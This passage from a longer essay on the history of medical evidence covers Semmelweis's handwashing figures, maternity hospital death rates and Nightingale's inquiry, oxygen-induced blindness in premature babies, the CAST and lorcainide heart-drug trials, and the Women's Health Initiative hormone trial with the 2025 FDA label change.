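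In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student accidentally cut him during an autopsy. Kolletschka's body showed much the same damage as those of women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that particles from a corpse had killed him, and that doctors and students were carrying the same particles on their hands to women in labour. In mid-May he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution before entering the clinic.

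| Period in the doctors' clinic | Conditions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| July 1840 – October 1846 | Frequent autopsies | 2,117 of 18,793 (11.3%) |
| November 1846 – March 1847 | Few autopsies | 75 of 1,523 (4.9%) |
| April – May 1847 | Frequent autopsies, washing from mid-May | 93 of 606 (15.3%) |
| June 1847 – February 1849 | Chlorine washing | 122 of 6,189 (2.0%) |

Deaths had already fallen by more than half in the winter before handwashing began. Semmelweis attributed this to a change of staff, because Breit, the doctor who replaced him as first assistant that winter, rarely did autopsies, and neither did Breit's students. Semmelweis did them regularly, so if his theory was right, he had been one of the main carriers himself. He returned on 20 March, and in April 57 of 312 women died.

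In 1848, the only full calendar year of washing under Semmelweis, the gap between the clinics had disappeared, and 1.3% of the women died in each. But the death rate in the midwives' clinic had also fallen by nearly two-thirds since the early 1840s, so washing probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in the doctors' clinic. Its benefit was still very large under either of two assumptions about what would have happened without it. If the doctors' clinic would have improved in the same proportion as the midwives' clinic, its death rate would have been about 36 per 1,000, and washing prevented about 24 deaths per 1,000 women. If it would have improved by the same number of deaths per 1,000, washing prevented about 63.

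Deaths among newborns followed a similar pattern. Between 1841 and 1846, 7.6% died in the doctors' clinic and 3.8% in the midwives' clinic. In 1848 the rates were 4.2% and 3.2%. The rate fell by 2.8 percentage points more in the doctors' clinic, and Stang and colleagues put the plausible range at 1.9 to 3.9 points.

Schlumbohm warns against relying on newborn death rates from Vienna, because the hospital sent most babies to a foundling home soon after birth and would have missed many later deaths. This matters less when comparing two clinics if both sent their babies there. According to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*, the foundling home's physician, Bednar, reported in 1850 that blood poisoning in newborns had become very rare, and gave Semmelweis the credit.

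### Why leading obstetricians rejected the theory

*The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) argues that Semmelweis's supporters announced his discovery too early. The popular version of the story faults only his colleagues, who were too proud to listen after he had proved his case.

Ferdinand von Hebra, a Viennese physician who supported Semmelweis, published the first results at the end of 1847. They covered only seven months, in which 3.04% of the women died. Deaths had risen again that autumn. Semmelweis attributed the rise in September to careless washing by students, and the deaths in October to a patient with a foul-smelling cancer of the womb. Doctors had examined her and then other women, almost all of whom caught the fever and died. He realised that infection could come from living patients as well as corpses,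 and told staff to wash between examinations. But his supporters had announced to Europe a theory that attributed the fever to corpses alone.

Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, replied that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill anyone, and that the fall in deaths might be a fluctuation. Johann Klein, who ran the doctors' clinic, also thought the fall was natural variation. He compared the 3.04% death rate with a rate of 5.6% for the first five months of the year. According to Lynøe and colleagues, the 5.6% came from a mistake in a table, which gave 912 births for February instead of 312. The correct rate was 7.8%.

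Klein's objection was reasonable at the time. Childbed fever came in outbreaks, and in 1841 the monthly death rate had ranged from less than 1% to more than 22%, so seven better months could have been a lull. Even the smaller drop, from 5.6% to 3.04%, would have been too large to be luck if each woman's risk had been independent of the others', but in an outbreak it was not. By early 1849 there had been 21 better months, which were much harder to dismiss, but Semmelweis did not publish his full figures until his book of 1861.

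The theory also conflicted with the beliefs of most physicians, who blamed childbed fever on bad air or on several causes acting together. Nobody had yet shown that germs caused it. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* quotes the American obstetrician Charles Meigs, who asked how a contagion could be deadly to women around childbirth and harmless to everyone else. Kolletschka's death was good evidence against this objection, because the same disease seemed to have killed a man with a cut.

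Semmelweis came to insist that decaying animal matter caused every case of the fever. Zuzana Parusniková, whose work Lynøe and colleagues discuss, thinks this claim was the main reason for the hostility toward him. Lynøe and colleagues give more weight to the premature announcement and to what doctors would have had to admit if he was right, namely that they had killed thousands of women and that midwives had been the safer attendants.

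Some of the resistance does fit the legend. In 1848 Josef Skoda, another of Semmelweis's supporters, proposed a commission to examine the evidence, including the lower death rate among women who gave birth in the street. The faculty agreed but left Klein off the commission. He protested, and the ministry stopped the commission before it could start work. Klein later refused to extend Semmelweis's appointment.

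Semmelweis then tried to prove his theory by experimenting on rabbits. Seven of the nine rabbits in his first experiment showed damage like that in the women, but a colleague's further experiments gave unclear results. The colleague advised him to continue the clinical trial, but he no longer had a post that allowed him to. His book was long and repetitive, and he insulted his opponents.

Many obstetricians who rejected Semmelweis's theory still adopted chlorine washing. In Britain, where more doctors thought the fever was contagious, some were already washing. Oliver Wendell Holmes had argued in Boston in 1843 that birth attendants carried the disease. A doctor could reasonably doubt that corpses explained every case and still wash, since washing was easy and seemed to work.

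But washing worked only if people did it properly. Semmelweis's successor in Vienna, Carl Braun, opposed his theory but kept the handwashing rule, at least officially. In 1854 the death rate in the doctors' clinic reached 9.1%. Semmelweis suspected that Braun's attitude had led students to neglect washing, which is plausible, although nobody measured how often they washed.

### Births at home and in hospital

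The comparison between the two Vienna clinics leaves out women who gave birth at home. Even the midwives' clinic, with 36 deaths per 1,000 births in the early 1840s, was far more dangerous than an ordinary home birth. In 1866 the Paris surgeon Léon Le Fort published figures from across Europe that showed 4,405 deaths in 934,781 home births, or 4.7 per 1,000. Florence Nightingale's *Introductory notes on lying-in institutions* (1871) summarizes his tables and gives 30,394 deaths in 888,312 hospital births, or 34 per 1,000. Sinclair's *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (1909) gives slightly more hospital deaths but the same rate.

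In Le Fort's totals, about two-thirds of the home births were in London, while about 60% of the hospital births were in Vienna and Paris. A comparison within Paris alone is fairer, and it gives a similar result. Sinclair reports that 4.8% of mothers who gave birth in the city's six great maternity institutions died, compared with just under 0.6% of those who gave birth at home.

Hospital directors said that their patients were poor, disorderly and often ill when they arrived. Most were poor, but so were many women who gave birth at home with help from London charities. The Royal Maternity Charity lost 53 mothers in 17,242 home deliveries, about three per 1,000. Nightingale also collected figures from workhouses, which took in some of the poorest women in England. In the Liverpool workhouse, where most of the mothers were unmarried, nine per 1,000 died, compared with 25 per 1,000 at Queen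 Charlotte's, a London maternity hospital. Poverty cannot explain why the hospital's rate was higher.

Difficult births do not explain much of the gap between hospital and home death rates either. Schlumbohm found only one emergency admission during labour in the surviving Göttingen case books, because doctors usually went to the woman's home when something went wrong. Hospitals did have a much higher share of first births, which are riskier. At Göttingen they made up 59% of births, compared with about a quarter in the general population. In England a first birth was about 45% more dangerous than the average birth. With these figures, the extra first births would raise a hospital's death rate by about 20%, but Le Fort's death rate for hospital births was more than seven times his rate for home births.

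Hospital records also missed women who died after going home. For a hospital that discharged women two weeks after the birth, Schlumbohm estimates that multiplying the recorded deaths by 1.21 corrects for this. The correction roughly cancels the effect of the extra first births.

Some hospitals were much safer than Le Fort's average. In the early nineteenth century the hospitals at Kiel, Heidelberg and Leipzig lost about nine mothers per 1,000, close to the rate for all births in several German regions. The hospitals' rates would be somewhat higher if they included deaths after discharge. Berlin's university clinic lost 16 per 1,000 when the city as a whole lost fewer than seven.

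The historian Lisa Forman Cody has argued that London's eighteenth-century maternity hospitals were at least as safe as home in some years. At the British Lying-in Hospital, 3.5 mothers per 1,000 died in the 1790s. But the rate over the whole half-century was 15 per 1,000, and Schlumbohm objects to setting aside epidemic years. A woman choosing a hospital could not know whether an outbreak would begin while she was there.

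Nightingale found better evidence of a safe hospital in Waterford, Ireland, where a small charity put eight beds in two rooms of an ordinary house. Nine mothers died there in 2,656 deliveries over 23 years, or 3.4 per 1,000. She also described an army hut at Colchester with no deaths in 252 deliveries. At the English average of 5.1 deaths per 1,000 births, a run of 252 without a death would happen by chance more than a quarter of the time, so this record is weak evidence that the hut was safer than average.

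Small hospitals were not always safe. Le Fort's three smallest had an average death rate of more than 8%. The safest places tended to have few women in the building at once and staff who did not nurse the sick. They sent mothers home quickly and had no students coming from the dissecting room.

### Nightingale's own wards

Nightingale had a personal reason for collecting these figures. In 1862 the fund named after her had opened maternity wards at King's College Hospital in London to train midwifery nurses for the country poor. The organisers believed they had taken every precaution. They had hired a skilled midwife, shut the wards off behind their own doors and limited visits by medical students.

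In nearly six years, 26 women died in 780 deliveries, or 33.3 per 1,000. At the national rate, about four would have died. Yet the school had been open for more than five years before anyone drew the committee's attention to the deaths. From 1862 to 1866, two to five women died in the wards each year, out of roughly 100 to 160 deliveries, and each death had its own date and diagnosis. Most of the 26 deaths were from childbed fever and related infections, and only one, from a haemorrhage, was due to an accident of childbirth.

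The worst year was 1867. In January a patient with erysipelas, a spreading skin infection, gave birth in a general ward and died of childbed fever. The hospital kept her midwife away from the maternity wards for a considerable time, but a series of deaths followed there until the hospital closed those wards in November. Nightingale's inquiry then found that staff had ignored the limits on students. There was also a post-mortem room almost under the ward windows, and its smell reached the wards.

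She blamed foul air and "blood-poisoning". She cited the difference between the Vienna clinics as a reason to separate midwifery from other hospital teaching, but did not try to explain it. Like Semmelweis, she could identify dangerous practices without fully understanding the disease. She wanted every delivery recorded, along with any death within a month, even if the woman had gone home, and wrote that a death in childbirth was "almost a subject for an inquest".

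Nightingale asked in print whether maternity hospitals, as then built and run, "should not be forthwith closed". She thought general hospitals should close their maternity wards at once and most women should give birth at home. She wanted to keep some maternity institutions because some women were destitute and midwives had to learn somewhere. Her plan for a new midwifery school had no more than four beds to a ward, a separate infirmary for the sick and no medical students. It would be expensive, but she warned that converting any available building instead would mean "killing a certain number of mothers" to train midwives.

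## Oxygen for premature babies, heart-rhythm drugs and hormone therapy

By the middle of the twentieth century doctors knew how to run randomised trials, but they still adopted many treatments without them. Hospitals gave premature babies extra oxygen for weeks at a time. Cardiologists prescribed drugs to steady the heartbeat after a heart attack, and millions of healthy women took hormones that their doctors expected to protect their hearts. Trials eventually found that all three treatments caused serious harm. Doctors then cut back so far on oxygen, and perhaps on hormones, that some patients suffered from going without.

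### How oxygen blinded babies

In February 1941 the Boston paediatrician Stewart Clifford visited a three-month-old girl born prematurely, and told her family he feared she could not see. She had a greyish membrane behind the lens of each eye. Within a week he found the same thing in a second premature baby. Doctors named the disease retrolental fibroplasia, and now call it retinopathy of prematurity. According to William Silverman's book *Retrolental Fibroplasia: A Modern Parable* (1980), it had blinded about 10,000 children by 1953, 7,000 of them born in the United States.

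Both of Clifford's patients had spent time in oxygen-enriched incubators, which was standard care. The paediatrician Richard Day (1980), in *Retrolental Fibroplasia: A Medical and Legal Tragedy*, explained why this had seemed sensible. Most premature babies who died appeared to die of breathing trouble, and the nerve damage in survivors resembled that of full-term babies who had been short of oxygen at birth. Premature babies often breathe irregularly, but extra oxygen steadied their breathing, so staff could see an improvement. Young animals tolerated even pure oxygen. *Changing Recommendations and Practice in the Use of Oxygen* quotes a standard 1953 textbook, which advised that higher concentrations "appear to do no harm".

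The damage takes weeks to appear, which made the cause hard to find. In a premature baby, the blood vessels of the retina are still growing, and high oxygen makes them narrow and wither. Part of the retina is then short of oxygen, and new vessels grow in a tangle. In most babies this resolves, but in some the new vessels bleed and leave scars that detach the retina. The ophthalmologist Norman Ashton saw the first stage in kittens, whose growing retinal vessels disappeared after four days in 75% to 80% oxygen. Because the final damage came from a lack of oxygen in the retina, some doctors thought babies were getting too little oxygen. When babies' eyes were getting worse, a group in Philadelphia treated them by putting them back into oxygen.

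Researchers proposed more than 50 causes of the blindness. Silverman described how he came to believe in a false cure. In 1950 he and his colleagues in New York gave a hormone called ACTH to a baby with early eye changes. The eyes improved, got worse when the doctors lowered the dose, and improved again when they raised it. The hospital then treated 31 babies, of whom 25 went home with normal eyes and two went blind. At another hospital, which did not use ACTH, six of seven babies with early changes went blind.

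The difference in blindness was about thirteenfold, and chance would produce one that large less than once in ten thousand times. This might have been enough to recommend ACTH without a trial under the rule of thumb that Glasziou and colleagues proposed. But Silverman's group ran a randomised trial because two untreated babies had recovered. About a third of the babies on ACTH went blind, compared with a fifth of those without it, and more of the ACTH babies died. Silverman explained in *The Lesson of Retrolental Fibroplasia* (1977) that about three-quarters of babies with early changes recover on their own. The disease was therefore too unpredictable for the rule to apply.

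Comparisons between hospitals were confusing too. Charity Hospital in New Orleans had the largest premature-baby unit in the country and gave oxygen continuously, yet it had no cases. Paediatricians took some time to discover that, as Day explains, much of the oxygen was escaping, because the incubators had open vents and nurses had to lift the lid to feed or dress a baby. A researcher who recorded only whether a hospital gave oxygen would have counted Charity Hospital as strong evidence that oxygen was harmless. In England the pattern suggested that oxygen was harmful. The disease had recently appeared there, and the Birmingham doctor Mary Crosse noted that liberal use of oxygen began once the new National Health Service gave hospitals money for modern incubators and the expensive gas.

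### The trial of 1953–54

Arnall Patz, a young eye doctor in Washington, tried giving some premature babies less oxygen than usual. The nurses were convinced this would kill the babies. Patz recalled that some of the older nurses turned the oxygen on at night for babies who were supposed to go without it, and turned it off before they left in the morning. His results, from 76 babies, pointed to oxygen as the cause of the blindness but did not end the argument.

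When specialists met in Maryland early in 1953, most wanted a larger randomised trial. Some thought a trial would be immoral because the evidence against oxygen was already strong enough. Others thought it wrong to withhold oxygen, because babies might die or suffer brain damage. The planners tried to limit both risks by giving the usual oxygen to only about one baby in twelve. After three months, if death rates were similar in the two groups, no new babies would get it.

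Eighteen hospitals took part from July 1953 to June 1954. They enrolled 786 babies who weighed 1.5 kilograms or less at birth and had survived their first 48 hours. A centre in Detroit assigned each baby's treatment by telegram, so local doctors could not choose it. For the first three months, one baby in every three received routine oxygen, at a concentration above 50% for 28 days. The others received oxygen only when they seemed to need it, and never above 50%. After 68 babies had entered the routine group, all new babies received restricted oxygen.

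Of the babies whose eyes doctors could follow for long enough, 12 of 53 in the routine group (23%) developed the scarring form of the disease, compared with 35 of 533 in the restricted group (7%). Most of the restricted group joined after the routine group was complete, so some other change during the year could have contributed. But luck alone would hardly ever produce so large a difference, and the result agreed with Patz's trial and Ashton's experiments on kittens. Kinsey, the biochemist who led the study, announced the findings in September 1954. Within a year most hospitals had cut their use of oxygen, and the epidemic ended.

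### The cost of restricting oxygen

The trial also seemed to show that restricting oxygen was safe. Death rates were 22% with routine oxygen and 21% with less, according to *Oxygen diffusion kinetics, buffering capacity and phenotype*. But with only 68 babies in the routine group, the margin of error was about ten percentage points in either direction. The trial also left out babies who died in their first 48 hours, when most deaths of premature babies occur, so it could not properly test whether restricting oxygen increased deaths. The planners thought they could learn nothing about the eyes from these early deaths. According to Silverman, the 48-hour rule also placated the nurses, who feared the restriction and strongly resisted it.

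Hospitals then kept oxygen concentrations below 40%, a limit that the trial had not supported. New York City's health department had recommended it in April 1954, before the results were out. The trial found that the danger to the eyes grew with the length of treatment and did not depend on the concentration. No amount of oxygen above the level in ordinary air was free of risk. The limit could also be too low for a baby with sick lungs. In the 1960s, when doctors became able to measure oxygen in small samples of arterial blood, they found that many babies with breathing trouble were short of oxygen at 40%.

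Lawsuits helped to keep the limit in place. In 1980, according to Day, a man in New York won $2.88 million because oxygen had blinded him as a baby. He had been in the trial group that received the usual care of the time. A doctor who gave too much oxygen risked blinding a child whose family could sue, while a death from too little would look like one of the many that premature birth caused anyway.

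The first warning came more than five years after the trial. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, Mary Ellen Avery and Ella Oppenheimer compared premature babies born when oxygen was plentiful with those born after it was restricted. In 1944–48, 95 of 1,152 babies (8%) died in their first week, compared with 186 of 1,492 (12%) in 1954–58. Deaths with signs of the most common fatal lung disease rose from 17 to 56. In his book, Silverman praises the two doctors for concluding cautiously, since the babies or their care could have changed in other ways over a decade.

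In England, Alison McDonald examined 1,081 children aged six to eight who had been born prematurely. Among the 194 born before 31 weeks of pregnancy, those who had received oxygen for longer were more often blind but less often had spastic diplegia, a form of cerebral palsy that mainly affects the legs. Doctors had chosen how long each baby received oxygen, so the comparison was not a fair test. But sicker babies probably received more oxygen, which should have made oxygen look worse for the brain.

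Kenneth Cross, of the London Hospital Medical College, published the best-known estimate of the harm from restricting oxygen in 1973. Deaths on the day of birth had been falling steadily in England and Wales, but the fall slowed at about the time the restrictions began. Cross extended the earlier trend and found about 700 more deaths a year than expected. He divided these excess deaths by the drop in blindness and concluded that 16 babies had died for each one whose sight was saved, which implies only about 44 cases of blindness prevented a year.

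This estimate holds only if deaths would otherwise have kept falling at the same rate. Silverman pointed out that the slowdown also coincided with new medicines against infection, which later proved dangerous to premature babies. Bolton and Cross (1974), in *Further Observations on Cost of Preventing Retrolental Fibroplasia*, tested the oxygen explanation on records from New York. As they had predicted, only babies of low birth weight were affected, and the effect was stronger in New York City than in the rest of the state. This fits their explanation, but dangerous medicines would also have harmed the smallest babies most. The ratio of 16 to one is too uncertain to use as a measurement, although Cross was probably right that the restrictions killed many babies.

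Randomised trials began to settle the question only decades later, after hospitals had pulse oximeters, skin sensors that measure oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. SUPPORT, an American trial published in 2010, assigned 1,316 babies born before 28 weeks to a saturation target of 85–89% or 91–95%. Doctors already used both ranges, and according to *Comparative effectiveness research*, earlier evidence suggested no difference in survival between them.

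According to the review *Retinopathy of prematurity*, 19.9% of babies in SUPPORT died with the lower target, compared with 16.2% with the higher one. Severe eye disease affected 8.6% with the lower target and 17.9% with the higher. The lower target therefore caused roughly one extra death for every two or three babies it spared from severe eye disease. A similar trial based in Canada found almost no difference in either outcome, with death rates of 16.6% for the lower target and 15.3% for the higher. But SUPPORT's result was worrying enough that two other trials, in Britain and Australia, stopped recruiting early.

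As planned in advance, researchers pooled five such trials, which included 4,965 babies. *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care* reports that the lower target led to more deaths and more cases of a dangerous bowel disease, while the higher target led to more eye disease. Rates of severe visual impairment were the same, presumably because doctors can now treat most eye disease before it causes blindness. The two groups' actual oxygen levels overlapped more than intended, so the targets' effects may differ more than these results show. International bodies recommend a target of 90–95%.

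These trials compared two narrow oxygen ranges in modern intensive care units, so they cannot confirm Cross's figure for the 1950s. They show that a small reduction in oxygen can kill some premature babies, and that the 68 babies in the original routine group were far too few to rule out such an effect.

### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) noted in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these extra beats are a risk factor for death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. Sudden death after a heart attack usually happens when the ventricles fall into a chaotic rhythm and stop pumping. Doctors reasoned that an extra beat could set off this rhythm, so a drug that removed the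 extra beats should save lives. They could also see the drugs' effect on the beats. A doctor could record a patient's heartbeat for a day, prescribe a drug, and find far fewer extra beats in the next recording.

The number of extra beats was only a surrogate endpoint for survival. Extra beats could be a sign of a badly damaged heart but contribute little to the patient's risk of death, and a drug could remove the extra beats while making a fatal rhythm more likely.

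In 1987 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether the drugs saved lives. According to a trial record published by Veeva, all patients first took the drugs without blinding, and only those whose extra beats responded entered the randomised part. This design favoured the theory that reducing extra beats would save lives, because the drugs had already reduced them in every patient the trial compared.

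In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim results and stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), or one extra death for every 21 people treated. Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 on the drugs and five on placebo, often when a patient had another heart attack and went into shock. Echt and colleagues did not know how the drugs had caused these deaths.

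Patients who survived gave their doctors no reason to suspect the drugs. The two groups had similar rates of fainting, chest pain, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks. A cardiologist would have seen better heart recordings and patients who felt much like anyone else recovering from a heart attack. When one of them died suddenly, the damaged heart was the obvious explanation. Even among 50 such patients, there would have been about four deaths in ten months instead of two without the drugs, a difference that could easily have been bad luck.

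The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, which also proved dangerous. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with three of 660 without it. The researchers found no clear difference over the longer term and judged it very unlikely that the drug would save lives.

### The lorcainide trial

An earlier trial had found more deaths with a closely related drug, but its results went unpublished for 13 years. In 1980 a British team gave lorcainide or a placebo to patients who had probably just had a heart attack. According to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, nine of 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with one of 47 on placebo. Chance would produce a difference this large about once in a hundred trials.

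The six-week heart recordings seemed to favour lorcainide, but they left out any patients the drug had already killed. Of the 24 lorcainide patients with recordings, two had severe rhythm disturbances (8%), compared with 13 of 34 on placebo (38%). Half of the lorcainide group had no recording by then because they had died or left the study. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent" and noted that they had not designed the trial to measure survival.

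According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, which counts 49 patients on the drug instead of 48, the researchers put the deaths down to chance and the manufacturer dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons. The results were not published until 1993, four years after CAST had stopped encainide and flecainide. The researchers then wrote that earlier publication "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead".

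In 1980, it was reasonable to suspect that the ten deaths in a small trial were split unevenly by chance. But because the researchers didn't publish the trial, others couldn't combine it with similar trials, which might have shown whether chance was the explanation. This is one reason researchers must now register many trials before starting them. Publication might not have stopped doctors from prescribing these drugs, though, because they kept doing so after other authors questioned, as early as 1983, whether the drugs worked. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* describes safety data from 1980 and 1985 that linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in 1985 for a dangerous fast rhythm, not for the extra beats that CAST later studied.

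Moore's *Deadly Medicine* claimed that the drugs had killed more Americans than combat had in wars such as Korea or Vietnam. At the death rates in CAST, causing 50,000 extra deaths would require treating about a million similar patients for ten months each. It is much more certain that the drugs killed patients in the trial than that so many similar patients took them.

Some cardiologists think their profession then became too cautious. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning for people who have had a heart attack, but argues that doctors extended it without direct evidence to people with thickened hearts, diseased heart muscle or stable coronary disease. This may be right, since patients in CAST were at unusually high risk. Still, a lack of evidence that flecainide harms these other patients doesn't show that it is safe for them. Later trials found that restricting oxygen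 for premature babies led to more deaths, but no comparable trial supports the argument about flecainide.

### Why women on hormones looked healthier

At menopause a woman's ovaries produce much less oestrogen, which can cause hot flushes, poor sleep and bone loss. Hormone therapy replaces the oestrogen. Women who still have a womb also take a progestin, because oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the womb lining. More than a quarter of American women took these drugs in the 1990s (Perrone, 2025, *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*). Doctors and patients expected them to prevent heart disease and dementia as well as relieve symptoms.

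Many non-randomised studies had found 40% to 50% less heart disease among women who took hormones. But these women differed from others in ways that protect the heart. They had usually seen a doctor, could pay for a prescription, and were well enough for the doctor to think the drugs safe. Such women are also more likely to exercise, avoid smoking and have their blood pressure treated. Researchers could adjust for habits they had measured, but not for everything that makes one person healthier than another.

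Confounding of this kind probably does not explain the whole error. A later trial found that hormones raised the risk of heart disease by 29%. If they had the same effect in the earlier studies, the women taking them must have started with less than half the usual risk to end up 40% below it. How researchers chose the women probably also contributed. Researchers who begin by asking women whether they take hormones will find mostly long-term users and miss many who had a heart attack soon after starting. In the later trial, the relative increase in risk was large in the first year, when 43 women on hormones and 23 on placebo developed heart disease.

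### The Women's Health Initiative

Between 1993 and 1998 the Women's Health Initiative, a research programme paid for by the US government, enrolled 16,608 mostly healthy women aged 50 to 79 who still had a womb. Chance assigned them to take a daily pill of oestrogen and progestin or an identical placebo. The researchers planned to follow them for about eight and a half years, but the safety board recommended stopping in May 2002, after an average of 5.2. Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues (2002), in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*, reported these results:

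| Outcome | Cases a year per 10,000 women on hormones | Cases a year per 10,000 women on placebo | Change in risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 | +29% (+2% to +63%) |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 | +41% (+7% to +85%) |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16 | 8 | +113% (+39% to +225%) |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 | +26% (0% to +59%) |
| Bowel cancer | 10 | 16 | −37% (−57% to −8%) |
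| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | −34% (−55% to −2%) |
| Death from any cause | 52 | 53 | −2% (−18% to +18%) |

To estimate the hormones' overall effect, the researchers counted the first time each woman had one of the major diseases they were tracking, broke a hip, or died of another cause. The hormones caused 19 more of these events a year for every 10,000 women, or about one more for every 100 women over the trial. The risk to each woman was small, but millions of healthy women were taking the drugs for years, so it could add up to tens of thousands of illnesses.

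Cholesterol had been a misleading guide to the risk of heart disease. After a year, women on hormones had 12.7% less LDL (harmful) cholesterol and 7.3% more HDL (protective) cholesterol than women on placebo, yet they had more heart disease.

The trial had two weaknesses. First, 42% of the women on hormones stopped taking them at some point, which probably made both the harms and the benefits look smaller. Second, the researchers tested many outcomes several times, which increases the chance of a false alarm. When Rossouw and colleagues widened the confidence intervals to allow for this, the intervals for heart disease and breast cancer both included no effect. But the safety board had used a stricter test for breast cancer at each look at the data, with a limit fixed beforehand, and the result had clearly crossed that limit. An earlier trial in 2,763 women who already had heart disease had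 also found no benefit to the heart and an apparent increase in risk in the first year.

The overall balance did not include relief from hot flushes or better sleep, the main reasons many women want hormones. Rossouw and colleagues wrote that the trial did not address short-term treatment of menopausal symptoms. They concluded only that women should not use this pill to prevent heart disease, and noted that other doses and forms might have different effects.

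A parallel trial gave oestrogen alone to women who had had their wombs removed. According to *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial*, oestrogen raised the risk of stroke by 35% and lowered the risk of hip fracture by 33%, with no clear effect on heart disease. Over 13 years, invasive breast cancer was 21% less common among women who had taken it. The effect on breast cancer might therefore depend on which hormones a woman took, which someone who read in 2002 that "hormones cause breast cancer" could not have known.

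### How age changed the reading

The average participant was 63, and most were more than ten years past menopause, whereas women usually seek treatment for symptoms much earlier. In 2002 Rossouw and colleagues found no noteworthy difference by age in the effect on heart disease. Later analyses, which *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reviews, led to the "timing hypothesis" that hormones may be safer for the heart, or even protect it, if women start them near menopause. A new analysis of the trial, published in September 2025, found no increase in heart problems among women in their fifties who took hormones, an increase among those in their seventies, and no clear result for those in their sixties.

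The finding for women in their fifties is reassuring but imprecise, because they made up only a third of the participants and few women of that age have heart attacks, with or without hormones. Finding no increase also does not show that hormones prevent heart disease. Dividing a trial into age groups after it ends makes a chance difference more likely, so the hypothesis needs support from trials that recruit younger women.

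Age also matters because younger women have less heart disease to begin with. If hormones raised everyone's risk by the same percentage, they would cause fewer extra cases in younger women. A woman of 52 with severe hot flushes could therefore reasonably accept a percentage increase that would make no sense for a healthy woman of 70.

Prescriptions fell steeply after 2002 among women of all ages, including younger women with symptoms. The FDA then required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on every oestrogen product, including low-dose vaginal creams and tablets, which the trial had not tested. In 2020 about two million American women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription for hormone therapy, when about 41 million were aged 45 to 64. Many of the others had mild symptoms, medical reasons to avoid hormones or no wish to take them, so these figures cannot show how many went without a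 treatment that would have helped. But doctors and patients had applied the trial's result to women and products it did not cover, and some women probably endured symptoms as a result.

### The label change of 2025

On 10 November 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that the FDA would remove the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from hormone therapy products. The boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining would remain on oestrogen-only products that act throughout the body. Information about the other risks would stay lower down on the label. For hormones that act throughout the body, the new labels would recommend starting before age 60 or within ten years of menopause.

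Steven Fleischman, president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, told Perrone that patients who had discussed the risks with him for half an hour still became afraid when they saw the boxed warning. JoAnn Manson of Harvard Medical School, one of the trial's investigators, also supported the change. She thought the single warning scared everyone away, and hoped doctors would now pay more attention to each woman's age and health.

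HHS went further than this evidence allows. Its announcement dismissed the 2002 finding on breast cancer as statistically non-significant. That is roughly true of the ordinary confidence interval, which just reached no effect, but the announcement left out the stricter test that led the safety board to stop the trial. HHS also stated that hormones may reduce heart disease by as much as 50% and fractures by 50% to 60%. The first figure is close to the estimate from the non-randomised studies that the Women's Health Initiative set out to test. The second is about twice the reduction found in either of its hormone trials. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said that perhaps no other modern medicine could do more for women's health at a population level. Manson replied that the evidence for such broad benefits was not as conclusive as he had described.

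Other critics objected to how the FDA had reached its decision. In July, Makary had invited a dozen doctors and researchers to a meeting instead of convening one of the agency's standing advisory committees. The invitees overwhelmingly favoured hormone therapy, and many consulted for drug companies or prescribed hormones in private practice. Makary said that formal committees were slow, bureaucratic and costly, and that their members often had conflicts of interest. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a nonprofit health research centre, said he had undermined the FDA's credibility by not letting scientists examine the research at a public meeting. Consultant360 reported that the American Society of Clinical Oncology had warned that women who have had breast cancer should still avoid hormones that act throughout the body.

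Removing the boxed warning was a reasonable correction for younger women with symptoms, and especially for low-dose vaginal products. The claim that hormones prevent heart disease deserves more doubt, because doctors had believed it before on the same kind of evidence. The FDA has since approved new labels for a first group of six products, and 29 companies have submitted label changes at its request.

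## The institutions that corrected medicine

Louis, Semmelweis and Nightingale had good figures, but they could not make doctors act on them. In 2002, a single trial led doctors across the United States to write far fewer prescriptions for hormones. The researchers who ran it had the support of institutions that Louis had lacked. Governments, hospitals and journals built these institutions during the twentieth century, often after a disaster. The most effective ones could withhold something that doctors or companies needed, such as research money, a scarce drug, permission to sell or publication in a leading journal.

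### Counting what happened to each patient

Ernest Amory Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital, thought every hospital should follow its patients long enough to learn whether treatment had worked and, if it hadn't, to find out why. Proto (2015) describes the card he wanted surgeons to fill out for each patient, with the diagnosis and an account of the operation. Codman also wanted the hospital to promote surgeons for their results instead of their seniority.

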